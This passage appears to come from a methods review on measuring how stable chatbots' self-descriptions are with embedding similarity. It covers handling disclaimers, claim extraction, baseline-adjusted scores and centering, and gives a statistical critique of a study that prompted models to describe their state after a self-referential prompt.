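A fixed list of text to remove is easy to check and reuse. Lee and Park used one to remove JSON labels, which they knew in advance. Stock prose is less predictable, and it differs between chatbots. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compared how 18 models open their answers. The average distance between openings was 0.068 for two answers from the same model and 0.324 for answers from different models, nearly as high as the 0.357 for random pairs. A list based on one chatbot's habits would therefore remove its stock prose thoroughly but leave another's almost untouched, which could make a comparison between them worse.

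Common wording can be found without a prepared list by counting how often each word occurs. In *When Respondents Are Scarce*, Feng, Shafiei and colleagues (2026) deleted every word that occurred in at least half of their questionnaire items. Their main questionnaire has 38 items on nine subjects, so a word has to appear under at least five subjects to be deleted. But twenty answers to one question all share a subject, and their most common words may include the answer itself. If most of them say "I don't have feelings", the rule deletes all four words, which also erases "I have feelings" from any answer that says the opposite. The more consistently a chatbot repeats a claim, the more likely this rule is to delete it. It is safer to delete whole phrases that recur across answers to many different questions, because these are probably stock wording.

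Masking uses a language model to find certain kinds of text and replace each passage with a label. The model can recognize a reworded disclaimer that a list of phrases would miss. But the encoder also embeds the labels, so if every answer contains "[disclaimer]", the label adds a new component shared by all the embeddings. Deleting the labels before embedding avoids this.

Keyword extraction keeps only short terms. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) had a language model extract terms of one to four words from 92,800 answers about climate solutions, then measured how far apart the terms were. They wanted to ignore irrelevant text, which some of their models often produced, because it would have looked like variety. Keywords suit that subject because "carbon pricing" names a solution by itself. In a self-description, however, "preference" could come from a chatbot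 that says it has one, denies having one or doesn't know. The researchers also instructed the model not to extract terms found only in the question. If a chatbot was asked about feelings and denied having them, the model could easily skip "feelings" because of that instruction, which would remove the denial.

Rewriting each answer as a list of claims separates content from wording most completely. *CREDENCE* (2026) requires that each claim make at most one assertion, that no claim repeat another, that the list cover the whole source, and that it include everything the source names. A prompt in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) has other useful rules: the model must include only statements about the given issue, ignore sentences about the text itself, and return "EMPTY" if nothing remains.

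*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has the model copy claims word for word so that it can't silently correct them. But copying also preserves stock wording, so for self-descriptions the model could first copy out the relevant sentences and then rewrite them neutrally. Saving both versions shows at which step a claim changed. The researcher should use one prompt throughout, since *CREDENCE* reports that differences between prompts shifted an extraction score by up to 0.14.

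### What survived in questionnaire items

Feng and colleagues wanted to know whether embeddings group questionnaire items by meaning or only by repeated wording. Items that measure the same thing often share phrases as well as a subject. They therefore compared five versions of the similarity between items:

- Raw similarity is the ordinary cosine between the items' embeddings.
- Lexical-only similarity is a prediction from surface features, such as shared words, letter sequences and length.
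- Residualized similarity is what remains of the raw similarity after subtracting the part that those features predict.
- Boilerplate-stripped similarity uses the items without the words that occur in at least half of them.
- Paraphrase-controlled similarity uses the average embedding of 30 rewrites of each item, from a language model that was not allowed to use the questionnaire's template phrases.

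For each version *a*, they computed a block contrast:

$$BC_a = \frac{\bar{S}_{a,\text{within}} - \bar{S}_{a,\text{between}}}{SD(S_a)}$$

The numerator is the average similarity of items on the same subject minus that of items on different subjects, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the similarities. If same-subject items average 0.70, different-subject items average 0.50, and the standard deviation is 0.20, the contrast is 1. Adding a constant to every similarity, or multiplying every similarity by the same positive constant, leaves the contrast unchanged, so contrasts are comparable across versions with different scales. The share of structure that a version keeps is its contrast divided by the raw contrast, $R_a = BC_a / BC_{\text{raw}}$.

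| Version | Main questionnaire | US federal employee survey | Vocational interest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lexical-only | 83% | 76% | 80% |
| Residualized | 63% | – | – |
| Boilerplate-stripped | 85% | – | – |
| Paraphrase-controlled | 84% | 107% | 127% |

Surface features alone reproduced 83% of the structure in the main questionnaire, yet 63% remained after residualizing, which removes everything those features could predict. The two shares add up to more than 100% because items on the same subject tend to share both words and meaning, so meaning can account for more than the 17% that surface features missed. Self-descriptions that agree also often use the same words, so residualizing them would remove some real agreement along with the stock wording.

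In the two public surveys, paraphrasing made the groups more distinct. Feng and colleagues think the paraphrasing probably removed superficial similarities between items on different subjects. The effect also varied widely within the main questionnaire, where contrast after paraphrasing ranged from 24% to 135% of its original value across the nine subjects. An average correction from one set of questions could therefore be badly wrong for another.

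A researcher could apply the same formula to self-descriptions by treating the answers to each question as a group. A large share would show that the answers still form distinct groups without their stock wording, but not that their claims agree, because answers that contradict each other still share a subject.

### When masking widens a gap

Removing surface wording can strengthen a finding as well as weaken it, as Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) showed in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*. They compared teachers' comments on student essays with comments from six language models, and did the same for math problems. They masked details that could make similar texts look different: quotations from the student's essay, suggested replacements and suggested additions in the comments, and names, numbers and variables in the math problems.

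| | Essay comments | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Human texts, mean cosine before masking | 0.246 | 0.347 |
| Human texts, mean cosine after masking | 0.257 | 0.479 |
| Models' excess over humans before masking | 27–50% | 41–112% |
| Models' excess over humans after masking | 48–59% | 17–60% |

For essay comments, masking widened the gap between models and teachers, raising the models' average similarity by 0.04 to 0.09 but the teachers' by only 0.01. The models had given much the same advice about different quotations, and the quotations had made that advice look more varied.

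For math problems, masking narrowed the gap, although the models remained more alike than the human authors. It raised the human score by 0.13 and the models' scores by 0.03 to 0.12, apparently because more of the variety in the human problems had come from names and numbers. Part of every increase could also come from masking itself, which puts the same few labels into many texts.

These percentages depend on where an encoder's scale starts, but the raw differences between models and humans moved in the same directions. They rose from 0.07–0.12 to 0.12–0.15 for essay comments and fell from 0.14–0.39 to 0.08–0.29 for math problems.

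GPT-5-nano masked the text, and Tan and colleagues used a program to align each original with its masked version and recover the text behind each label. For the essay comments, they audited cases where this recovery failed, where a label had replaced the whole comment, where a label had replaced nothing, and where quotation marks didn't match. They ranked the remaining 168,441 comments by how much text the two versions shared, and read the 1,011 with less than 30% overlap. Across 3,010 audited comments, they found two masking errors. For the math problems, they found three errors among 468 suspicious cases and corrected 69 outputs in which the masking model had added stray text.

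This check is thorough at finding excessive masking, but it is less likely to catch a detail that the model failed to mask, because the two versions then look almost the same. A study of self-descriptions should also check a random sample of answers that no automatic test has flagged.

### When the disclaimer is the claim

A disclaimer such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings" can be the answer to the question, and a word list or frequency count doesn't show when it is.

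Deleting a disclaimer can hide the instability the researcher is looking for. Suppose chatbot A includes a sentence denying that it has feelings in all twenty of its answers. Chatbot B includes the same denial in ten answers and says "As an AI, I do have feelings of a kind" in the other ten. The rest of the text in their answers is equally varied. If the researcher removes both sentences as disclaimers, the chatbots get about the same score, even though all of A's pairs of answers take the same position and only 47% of B's do.

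A prompt borrowed from another study can cause this by accident. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) used a language model to extract opinions from simulated survey answers before comparing them. The model left out descriptions of the simulated person, factual statements and hedging. This makes sense for opinions on religion or economics, but the same prompt could remove almost everything from an answer about a chatbot's own feelings.

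The researcher should decide what counts as stock wording separately for each question, before seeing any scores. A useful test is whether deleting a sentence would change how a reader understands the answer. For example, if the question is what happens when the chatbot reads a sad story, "I don't have feelings" is at least part of the answer and should stay.

There are three reasonable ways to handle a disclaimer that answers the question. One is to keep a single normalized copy, replacing "As an AI, I don't have feelings", "I lack emotions" and similar sentences with "I do not have feelings." This keeps the claim and removes differences in phrasing, but it assumes that the original sentences mean the same thing. "I don't have feelings the way people do" allows for feelings of another kind, and normalizing it would remove that possibility. The identical sentences also add a shared component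 to the embeddings, and the encoder may still place "I have feelings" close to "I do not have feelings".

Another way is to code the disclaimer separately. The researcher records whether each answer affirms, denies or expresses uncertainty, then removes the disclaimer and embeds the rest. This gives a count of answers taking each position and a similarity score for the remaining text. It assumes the two parts make sense separately, which isn't always true. In "I don't have feelings, but something like curiosity shapes my answers", the second half alone sounds like a claim to an inner life.

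Separate coding can also leave nothing to embed. A one-line denial becomes an empty text, and many encoders still produce a vector for empty text, so two such answers would have a cosine of 1. The researcher should leave these answers out of the similarity score and report how many were excluded, because the score then describes only the answers that went beyond the disclaimer.

The last way is to report scores with and without the disclaimers. This assumes only that both results are worth knowing. If chatbot A scores 0.82 with disclaimers and 0.48 without, while B scores 0.74 and 0.55, A appears steadier in its disclaimers and B in the rest of its answers, so neither is simply "more stable". A true value need not lie between the two scores, since removing wording can raise or lower a score.

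For a yes-or-no question, separate coding is the best main analysis because cosine similarity is poor at distinguishing opposing positions. The full-text score is still worth reporting beside it. An open question such as "What are you?" has no single position to count, and a normalized copy loses less information than separate coding.

### Errors that extraction adds

A fixed template gives the extracted claims shared wording, which raises the score just as a shared disclaimer does. In the example above, three of the four claims contain "the system". Removing the repeated words before embedding reduces the problem, and so does using one template for every question. Balani and Panda ran a small, unreviewed experiment with one model family. Their summary template asked for a stance and a reason on some questions but for a conclusion and a method on the checkable ones, which could explain part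 of the difference in scores between the two groups.

A model that rewrites answers can also make them more alike. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three leading models rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style. Each feature shifted in the same direction in all three models, whether they were asked to improve the stories or just to rewrite them. First-person pronouns and words such as "because" became rarer, and abstract nouns became more common. In Claude Sonnet's versions, 78% of a wider set of 58 features varied less from story to story than in the originals. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by only about a third.

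These are changes in style, and van Nuenen found that the rewrites had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 with the originals. But a rewrite that reverses a claim can score that high too, so the score can't confirm that the rewrites kept the original claims. In a study of self-descriptions, the model might rewrite "I sometimes notice what might be a faint pull towards poetry" as "The system has preferences." If it simplifies every hedged answer this way, the answers will look more stable than they were.

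Short texts are harder to embed reliably because they provide less context. Peter and colleagues give the example of "buy less plastic", which they had labeled as individual action. A classifier based on embeddings labeled it as degrowth, the idea of shrinking the economy. Either label is defensible, and the full sentence might have shown which fit better. Similarly, "curiosity" on its own might refer to a feeling, a style of conversation or a trait that the chatbot denies having.

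Short texts also change what the average measures. Yao pools the terms or opinions from all the answers and compares every pair, as do Peter and colleagues. This measures variety well, but not stability. Suppose twenty identical answers each make three claims, and different claims have a cosine of 0.1 while identical ones have a cosine of 1. Of the 1,770 pairs in the pool, only 570 match, so the average is 0.39 even though the answers are perfectly stable.

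A better approach compares two answers at a time. It matches each claim in one answer to the closest claim in the other, does the same in reverse, and averages the similarity scores. The identical answers now score 1. An answer with many claims has more chances of a close match, so researchers still need to track the number of claims.

Matching can also work without any rewriting. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* matched answers sentence by sentence, using the same encoder as for whole answers. A shared disclaimer then counts as one matching sentence and doesn't affect the embeddings of the other sentences. The sentence-level scores correlated at 0.61 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.42 for whole answers.

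Another possibility is to retrain the encoder to ignore style. After Adeola did this, the share of cases in which the encoder ranked a faithful rewrite above a near-copy with one false fact rose from 0.4% to 29%. However, the average cosine for contradictory sentence pairs in another data set also rose, from 0.30 to 0.80, so the retrained encoder's scores would be even harder to interpret as agreement.

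### Checking what the extraction lost

Published checks have found different error rates. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims extracted from 15 answers and found one factual error and three missing claims. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports extraction errors in up to 8–12% of claims, based on 50 examples. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports no important viewpoints missing in just over 50 examples, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

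Checking only the claims that a model extracted can't reveal what it missed. Yao judged 98.2% of 398 extracted opinions to be correct, and repeated runs of the same extractor gave nearly identical lists. But when a different model extracted opinions from the same answers, the average overlap between the two lists was only 0.57, where 1 means identical. The ranking of the experimental conditions still hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.986. Extraction may therefore be reliable enough to compare groups of answers even when the list for any single answer is uncertain.

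For self-descriptions, people should list the claims themselves before they see the model's version:

1. Draw about sixty answers, with equal numbers from each chatbot, and remove anything that identifies the chatbot.
2. Have two people independently list the claims in each original answer, without seeing each other's lists or the model's.
3. Combine their lists, resolve disagreements, and compare the result with the model's list. Count the claims that the model lost, added or changed, with a separate count for lost hedges and negations.
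4. Compare these counts between chatbots, and between answers that affirm, deny or express uncertainty.
5. Extract claims from all the answers with a second model, and see whether the study's conclusion changes.

The two lists can also be used to estimate how many claims both readers missed. Suppose one reader finds 90 claims, the other finds 80, and 72 appear on both lists. If the readers work independently, the estimated total is 90 × 80 / 72, or 100. Together they found 98, so they probably missed about two. This is probably an underestimate, because both readers tend to notice the obvious claims and overlook the subtle ones. If the model's list contains 85 of the 98 claims, it is missing 13% of them.

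Which claims an extractor misses matters as much as how many it misses. If it mostly drops unusual claims, such as a mention of curiosity that appears in one answer in twenty, the remaining claims will be more alike and the score will rise. Losing 5% of the claims this way could distort the score more than losing 10% evenly across all claims. Peter and colleagues checked their extractor against 195 answers they had annotated by hand. It found 94% of the keywords, and no single topic accounted for more than 0.5% of the missed ones.

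## Setting a baseline with unrelated answers

On its own, a raw similarity score doesn't show whether a chatbot's repeated answers to a question about itself are more alike than its answers to unrelated questions. Suppose the repeated answers score 0.80. If the chatbot's answers to unrelated questions score 0.20 with one another, the repeated answers have a lot in common that is specific to the question. If the unrelated answers score 0.78, the repeated answers are hardly more alike than any two texts the chatbot writes.

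The remedy is to treat the similarity of unrelated answers as the zero point. If *S* is the raw score and *B* is the unrelated-answer baseline, meaning the average cosine between answers to different questions, the baseline-adjusted score is

$$A = \frac{S - B}{1 - B}$$

The baseline-adjusted score, (raw similarity − baseline) / (1 − baseline), is 0 when repeated answers are no more alike than unrelated ones and 1 when they are identical. A raw similarity of 0.80 becomes 0.75 with a baseline of 0.20, but 0.09 with a baseline of 0.78.

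The adjusted score also has a simple meaning in terms of distance. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance between two answers is 2(1 − cosine), so the formula is the same as

$$A = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared distance between repeated answers}}{\text{mean squared distance between unrelated answers}}$$

An adjusted score of 0.50 means that the squared distance between answers to the same question is half the squared distance between answers to different questions.

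### Why the baseline has to match the answers

The adjusted score depends heavily on which unrelated answers the researcher picks. Suppose the answers with the raw score of 0.80 all contain the same disclaimers. Unrelated answers with those disclaimers might have a baseline of 0.60, which gives an adjusted score of 0.50. Unrelated answers without them might have a baseline of 0.30, which gives 0.71. The second score is too high because the shared disclaimers count as agreement about the question.

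The shared-component model from earlier shows how large the error is. In that model, *S* = *a*² + (1 − *a*²)*c*, where *a*² is the weight of everything the answers share regardless of the question and *c* is the similarity of their specific content. If the baseline equals *a*², the adjusted score is exactly *c*. If the baseline has some other value *b*, the error is

$$A - c = \frac{(a^2 - b)(1 - c)}{1 - b}$$

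With *a*² = 0.60, *b* = 0.30 and *c* = 0.50, the adjusted score is 0.71 instead of 0.50, an error of 0.21. The error grows as the answers have less in common. At *c* = 0, answers that share no specific claims would still get an adjusted score of 0.43, while at *c* = 1 the error is zero. A baseline that is too low therefore inflates the scores of unstable chatbots the most.

A baseline can also be too high. If the encoder gives longer texts higher scores and the unrelated answers happen to be longer, *b* might be 0.70, and the same raw score of 0.80 would become 0.33.

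The baseline answers should therefore match the tested answers in register, disclaimers and length. The easiest way is to take them from the same data collection, with the same model, system prompt, temperature and token limit, and pair each tested answer with unrelated answers of nearly the same length. The length-matched placebo already does this if the replacements come from the same chatbot. If the researcher has removed stock wording from the tested answers, they should also remove it from the baseline answers.

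### What each baseline removes

| Baseline answers | What the adjustment removes | What can still raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random texts by other writers | The encoder's common direction | Subject, disclaimers, assistant register, length |
| Same model, other subjects | The encoder's direction and the model's usual tone and layout | Disclaimers about being an AI, the question's vocabulary |
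| Same model, other questions about itself | The encoder's direction, the model's tone and layout, its disclaimers, the general subject of AI | The question's vocabulary |
| Other models, same question | The encoder's direction, the question's subject and vocabulary, wording common to all assistants | One model's own stock phrases and layout |
| People, same question | The encoder's direction, the question's subject and vocabulary | Everything typical of chatbots |

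The similarity between random texts is the easiest baseline to obtain, and Liu and Shu recommend that every study report it before any trend. In their Reddit data, a single direction accounted for 99.9% of the raw similarity score under DeBERTa, 99.4% under BGE and 94.4% under all-mpnet-base, which leaves little room for differences in what people wrote. But the baseline also depends on what the texts are about. With all-mpnet-base, random pairs of answers from eight Stack Exchange sites had an average similarity of only 0.02, well below the average for the political Reddit comments.

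Answers on other subjects can serve as a baseline in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can show how consistent the model is on another subject, or how similar its answers to different questions are. Balani and Panda made the first kind of comparison, between repeated answers about the model's experience (0.657) and repeated answers to philosophical questions (0.808). The 0.808 is useful for comparison, but it can't serve as a zero point because each average compares answers to the same question. A zero point would come from comparing summaries of answers to different questions. If those averaged 0.30, rescaling so that this average becomes 0 and identical summaries stay at 1 would change the two scores to 0.51 and 0.73. If they averaged 0.60, the scores would become 0.14 and 0.52. Self-descriptions would be less stable than philosophical answers in both cases, but moderately stable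 in the first and barely stable in the second.

In their data, the four questions about experience all scored lower (0.62 to 0.71) than the four philosophical ones (0.80 to 0.82). However, only the questions about experience came after a special prompt, so the two groups differ in the preceding conversation as well as in subject.

For most studies of self-descriptions, the best baseline is the same chatbot's answers to other questions about itself, because these contain the same disclaimers. The questions need to call for different answers. "Do you have feelings?" and "Do you ever get bored?" may both produce a denial of feelings, which would raise the baseline and lower the adjusted score. With a raw score of 0.90 and a baseline of 0.85, the adjusted score would be 0.33, even if the chatbot denied having feelings every time. Questions about how it was trained, whether it can read images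 and which subjects it handles best would overlap less.

A baseline also cannot correct the encoder's weakness with contradictions. The chatbot that split evenly between claiming and denying preferences had a raw score of 0.92, and a baseline of 0.60 lowers this to 0.80, which is still fairly high.

Using other models' answers to the same question as the baseline makes the score measure how much more a model's answers resemble each other than they resemble other models' answers. If every chatbot denied having feelings in the same words, a perfectly stable chatbot would score close to 0.

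In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) used this kind of comparison for choices instead of embeddings. They gave ten models 110 choices between two short options and measured how closely the models' answers matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model matched a fresh copy of itself at 0.979, but unrelated models matched at about 0.89, so the adjusted value is 0.81. The baseline ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 depending on the models, which would put the adjusted value between 0.88 and 0.70.

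The baseline also kept the researchers from misreading their main experiment, which tested whether one model could imitate another by reading its self-description. In one case, the imitator's similarity to the model that wrote the description was 0.886 without reading it and 0.831 after reading it, so the high score after reading was not evidence that the description had helped.

### People and other models on the same questions

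Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, measured several of these baselines on the same 390 open-ended prompts, which were in 13 languages and came from a crowdsourced chat data set. About three people had answered each prompt, and the team collected 50 more answers per prompt from each of 23 open models. The average cosine similarity was 0.857 for two answers from the same model, 0.750 for two from different models and 0.657 for two from different people.

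The same 0.857 therefore becomes 0.58 with people as the baseline and 0.43 with other models. Both figures are correct, but the first includes whatever makes chatbots alike as a group, which the second mostly leaves out.

Length could have produced some of the gap, because the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the people's 585. Davey and colleagues therefore cut every answer to its first 500 characters and repeated two of their measurements:

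| Measure | Same model | Different people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 encoder, full answers | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 |
| BGE-M3 encoder, capped answers | 0.857 | 0.723 | 0.134 |
| Overlap in four-character sequences, full answers | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 |
| Overlap in four-character sequences, capped answers | 0.268 | 0.130 | 0.138 |

The gap hardly changed. The overlap measure uses no encoder, so the gap can't be a quirk of embeddings either. But the researchers acknowledge that the cap is a crude control. It shortened 80% of the models' answers but only 38% of the people's, so the comparison was often between the opening of a model's answer and a person's complete one. Asking the models for short answers would be a fairer test, since in 63% of cases none of a model's 50 answers was as short as the human ones.

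The human figure also mixes two kinds of variation. No one person answered the same question fifty times, so the 0.657 includes differences between people, which have no counterpart in the 0.857. Davey and colleagues chose this comparison because many users consult one chatbot where they might once have heard from many people. Comparing different models with different people is more even, and the models were still more alike in all 13 languages except Basque. The smallest models sometimes wrote incoherent text in Basque and Japanese, which lowered their similarity scores, so a low score does not always indicate varied answers.

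A human baseline makes less sense for self-descriptions than for ordinary chat prompts, because a person who answers "Do you have feelings?" is describing a human, not an AI. If people instead wrote what they expect a chatbot to say, the similarity between their answers would depend on popular ideas about chatbots.

### Testing a fixed answer

Another check is to score an answer that ignores the question entirely. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for systems that try to reconstruct the words a person is hearing from recordings of brain activity. Researchers often grade these reconstructions with BERT-F1, which uses embeddings to match the words of two texts. Zhang and colleagues graded a few fixed phrases that used no brain data.

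| Fixed output | BERT-F1 |
|---|---|
| "the the" | 0.868 |
| "the" | 0.826 |
| "In the eye the" | 0.814 |
| "I don't know" | 0.800 |

An earlier study reported a score of about 0.84 for reconstructions from real recordings. "The the" scored higher, even though its word error rate was above 95%.

The same paper gives an example of a length confound. When the recordings varied in length, a system that received random noise of the same duration as each recording still ranked the correct next word first 66.3% of the time, because the duration revealed which sentence it was. With recordings of equal length, the figure fell to 1.5%.

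For self-descriptions, the fixed answer could be a paragraph of only stock wording, such as a polite opening, a reminder that the chatbot is an AI and an offer of further help. The researcher embeds this paragraph once and averages its cosine similarity to the real answers. The paragraph shouldn't make any claim that answers the question, because its similarity to the real answers would then reflect genuine agreement.

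The adjusted-score formula needs the square of this average. In the shared-component model, two unrelated answers have a cosine of *a*², but a text made only of the shared part has a higher cosine, *a*, with each answer. If *a*² is 0.60, unrelated answers score 0.60 with each other, and the fixed paragraph scores about 0.77, the square root of 0.60, with each of them. An empty answer can therefore resemble the real ones more than they resemble each other, because it contains no specific claims that could differ from theirs. Something similar may explain the success of "the the".

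### An interval for the difference

*S* and *B* are estimated from the same answers. The two-level bootstrap described earlier, which resamples questions and then answers, can also estimate the uncertainty in the difference between them. In each round, the researcher computes *S* from pairs of answers to the same question and *B* from pairs of answers to different questions, then records *S* − *B* and the adjusted score *A*. If a question is drawn more than once, the researcher leaves pairs between its copies out of *B*.

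To compute an interval for a single question, the researcher keeps the questions fixed and resamples only the answers. None of this needs new embeddings, because the average cosine between the answers to two questions is the dot product of the two mean answer vectors.

Computing *S* and *B* in the same round matters because they tend to rise and fall together. Suppose their standard errors are 0.030 and 0.025, with a correlation of 0.6. The standard error of the difference is then 0.025. A researcher who treated the two as independent would get 0.039 and might dismiss a real difference as noise.

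The number of questions limits the baseline's precision, even when there are many pairs of answers. Five questions with twenty answers each yield 4,000 unrelated pairs, but these come from only ten pairs of questions, and a single unusual question would affect four of the ten. Davey and colleagues avoided overstating their sample size by reducing each prompt to one average for the models and one for the people, then testing the 390 paired differences.

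The adjusted score also magnifies errors when an encoder scores random texts above 0.9, because little of the scale is left above the baseline. For example, a raw score of 0.95 and a baseline of 0.92 give an adjusted score of 0.38. If the baseline were 0.91, the adjusted score would be 0.44, and if it were 0.93, the adjusted score would be 0.29.

### Did self-reflection make the models alike?

Berg and colleagues compared the self-descriptions of seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models across conditions instead of against a zero point. In the main condition, they gave the model a prompt that introduced a "self-referential feedback loop", with instructions to focus on focus itself, stay with the present state, feed its output back into its input and remain disciplined. After the model wrote a continuation, they prompted it to describe "any current state" in exactly five English adjectives, one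 per line.

In one of the three controls, the model wrote about the history of the Roman Empire before giving its adjectives. In another, it first generated ideas about consciousness, and in the last it went straight to the adjectives. Berg and colleagues embedded each set of adjectives with a large OpenAI encoder and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of sets within each condition.

| Before the adjectives | Mean cosine | Pairs | Texts implied |
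|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential prompt | 0.657 | 9,591 | 139 |
| Roman history | 0.628 | 8,646 | 132 |
| Ideas about consciousness | 0.587 | 10,731 | 147 |
| Nothing | 0.603 | 12,720 | 160 |

They found the differences highly significant, with *t*-values of 15.8, 38.5 and 35.1 against the three controls, in the order of the table. In a two-dimensional plot, the self-referential answers from all the models also formed one tight cluster. Because separate companies had trained the models on different data, the researchers suggested that self-reference leads models to a shared "attractor state", and argued that role-play would not easily explain the clustering.

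Limiting each answer to five adjectives avoids most of the problems in free-form answers. It leaves no room for a polite opening or a paragraph of disclaimers, and every answer has almost the same length and layout. Some disclaimers remained, since some control answers included "non-conscious", "unemotional" or "disembodied".

The statistics are weaker than they look. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, for the *n* texts in the column before it. The methods describe twenty answers from each of seven models, or 140 texts per condition. Two conditions have fewer and two have more, and the stated design doesn't explain the extra texts. If some models contributed more answers in one condition than in another, the averages aren't strictly comparable.

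The *t*-tests also treat thousands of pairs as independent, although each text appears in well over a hundred of them. The reported values imply that individual cosines had a standard deviation of about 0.12. If half of that variance comes from some texts being more typical than others, as in the earlier example with twenty answers, the smallest difference, from the Roman history control, is borderline at about 2 standard errors instead of 15.8. The other two differences are still clear, at about 4.9 and 3.9 standard errors. Even these figures overstate the evidence, because answers from one model resemble each other, and a claim about language models in general is based on only seven models.

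Another problem is that the averages mix pairs of answers from the same model with pairs from different models, though the conclusion is only about different models. With twenty answers per model, about 14% of pairs would come from the same model. If only these pairs had become more alike, their average similarity would have to be about 0.21 higher than in the Roman history control, which is possible, and about 0.51 higher than in the consciousness control, which is hardly credible. Some convergence between different models therefore seems likely, at least compared with the consciousness control. Reporting results separately for each of the 21 pairs of models would show whether it occurred.

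The most serious alternative explanation is that the models repeated words from the prompt. The paper prints one sample set per model for each condition. After the self-referential prompt, six of the seven sets contain "present", three contain "disciplined", and others contain "focused", "self-referential" or "looping". Of the 35 adjectives, 14 echo words in the prompt. The Roman history prompt included the phrase "informative text" and instructions to focus and remain disciplined, and 17 of the 35 adjectives given after it are echoes, such as "informative", "historical" and "focused". The other two conditions gave the models few or no words to echo in this way, and they have the two lowest scores.

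That pattern fits the vocabulary explanation, but echoes can't account for everything, because the history condition has slightly more of them but a lower score. "Recursive" also appears in four of the self-referential sets without being in the prompt, though it is an obvious word for a feedback loop. A better control would use the same vocabulary for another subject, such as asking the model to describe a thermostat that keeps feeding its present state back into itself. If the adjectives converged just as much, self-reflection would not be needed to explain the result.

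### Replies and partial replications

None of the follow-up studies described here repeats the adjective experiment, but several affect how to interpret its results. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that the models may be drawing on human self-descriptions in their training data. Berg and colleagues list this possibility among their study's limitations. It would help explain why separately trained models agree, because different training sets can still contain similar novels, diaries and meditation guides.

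Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked open models yes-or-no questions about consciousness after a similar self-referential prompt. The average probability of a "yes" about the model itself rose from 0.05 to 0.31 for Qwen3-32b, from 0.22 to 0.45 for Llama 3.1-70b and from 0.09 to 0.16 for GPT-OSS-20b. The rise came largely from a few questions, including whether the model can attend to its own mental states, which is close to what the prompt had just told it to do. The prompt also made Qwen and Llama less likely to say that humans are conscious, with the average falling from about 0.96 to 0.68 for Qwen and 0.62 for Llama. It seems to have unsettled their answers in general, not only those about themselves.

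However, there is some evidence that models can arrive at this kind of self-description without copying it. In *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026), models examined their own processing and invented words for what they found. Llama 70B came up with "loop", "shimmer" and "pulse", though none of the target words appeared in any prompt. But the paper's examples from a Qwen model are "mirror", "expand" and "resonance", which are not obviously the same vocabulary.

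Balani and Panda found low scores with the same self-referential prompt, but this doesn't contradict the adjective experiment. They compared one model's answers to different questions, while Berg and colleagues asked several models for the same thing after different prompts.

### Centering as a built-in baseline

Centering means subtracting the average embedding of a collection from every embedding before computing the cosines. In the shared-component model, this removes the shared part and leaves only the specific content. The cosine between the remaining vectors is *c*, the same value the adjusted score gives with a perfectly matched baseline.

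The collection therefore serves as the baseline, and the same rule applies to it. A suitable collection contains the same chatbot's answers to many questions about itself. Subtracting the average of Wikipedia sentences removes only the encoder's common direction. Subtracting the average of twenty answers to a single question removes too much, because that average includes the claims the answers repeat. The remainders then sum to zero, and the average cosine between them is about −0.05 no matter how stable the answers were.

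Centering can reverse a result even with a reasonable collection. Liu and Shu showed this with 293 short stories from a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which some writers saw story ideas from an AI and others worked alone. On the raw cosines, stories by writers who had seen one AI idea were more alike than those by unaided writers under all three of Liu and Shu's encoders, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations. The writers were randomly assigned to conditions, so there is good reason to believe this effect.

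Liu and Shu then subtracted the average embedding of all the stories from each one and rescaled the results to length one to compute cosines. The effect changed sign under every encoder, so the AI-assisted stories now looked more varied than the unaided ones. The effect was −0.39 standard deviations with BGE, −0.30 with DeBERTa and −0.23 with all-mpnet-base.

This happened because the AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average, partly because they made up two thirds of the stories in it. Subtracting the average left them with short vectors, and rescaling stretched these to the same length as the others, so small differences between similar stories became large differences in direction.

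A small example shows the reversal. Suppose the average of a collection is (10, 0). Two typical texts have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), and two unusual ones have (14, 2) and (14, −2). The typical pair is closer together and has the higher raw cosine, 0.98 against 0.96. After centering, the typical pair becomes (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. The unusual pair becomes (4, 2) and (4, −2), with a cosine of 0.60.

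Centering with rescaling could also make a chatbot that always gives a standard assistant answer look less stable than a more eccentric one, because its answers would be close to the average of all the chatbots. The risk is greater if that chatbot also contributed most of the answers in the collection. Centering also leaves an irregular length effect. For the same Reddit comments under DeBERTa, the centered similarity was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150.

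Liu and Shu recommend measures that skip the rescaling, such as the squared distance from each text to the centroid of the other texts in its group. Subtracting the same vector from every text shifts them all equally, so these distances don't change. On the short stories, this measure recovered the original effect, at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations.

For *n* answers with embeddings of length one, the average of these distances is

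$$\frac{n}{n-1}\,(1 - S)$$

With twenty answers and a raw score of 0.80, the measure is 0.21. It therefore ranks sets with the same number of answers in the same order as the raw score does, and it still needs a comparison with unrelated answers. The adjusted score supplies that comparison safely, because it divides by one average distance for the whole set and never stretches an individual answer. When centered and uncentered measures disagree about the direction of an effect, Liu and Shu advise reporting both and finding out why before choosing between them.

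## Checking the score against human judgments

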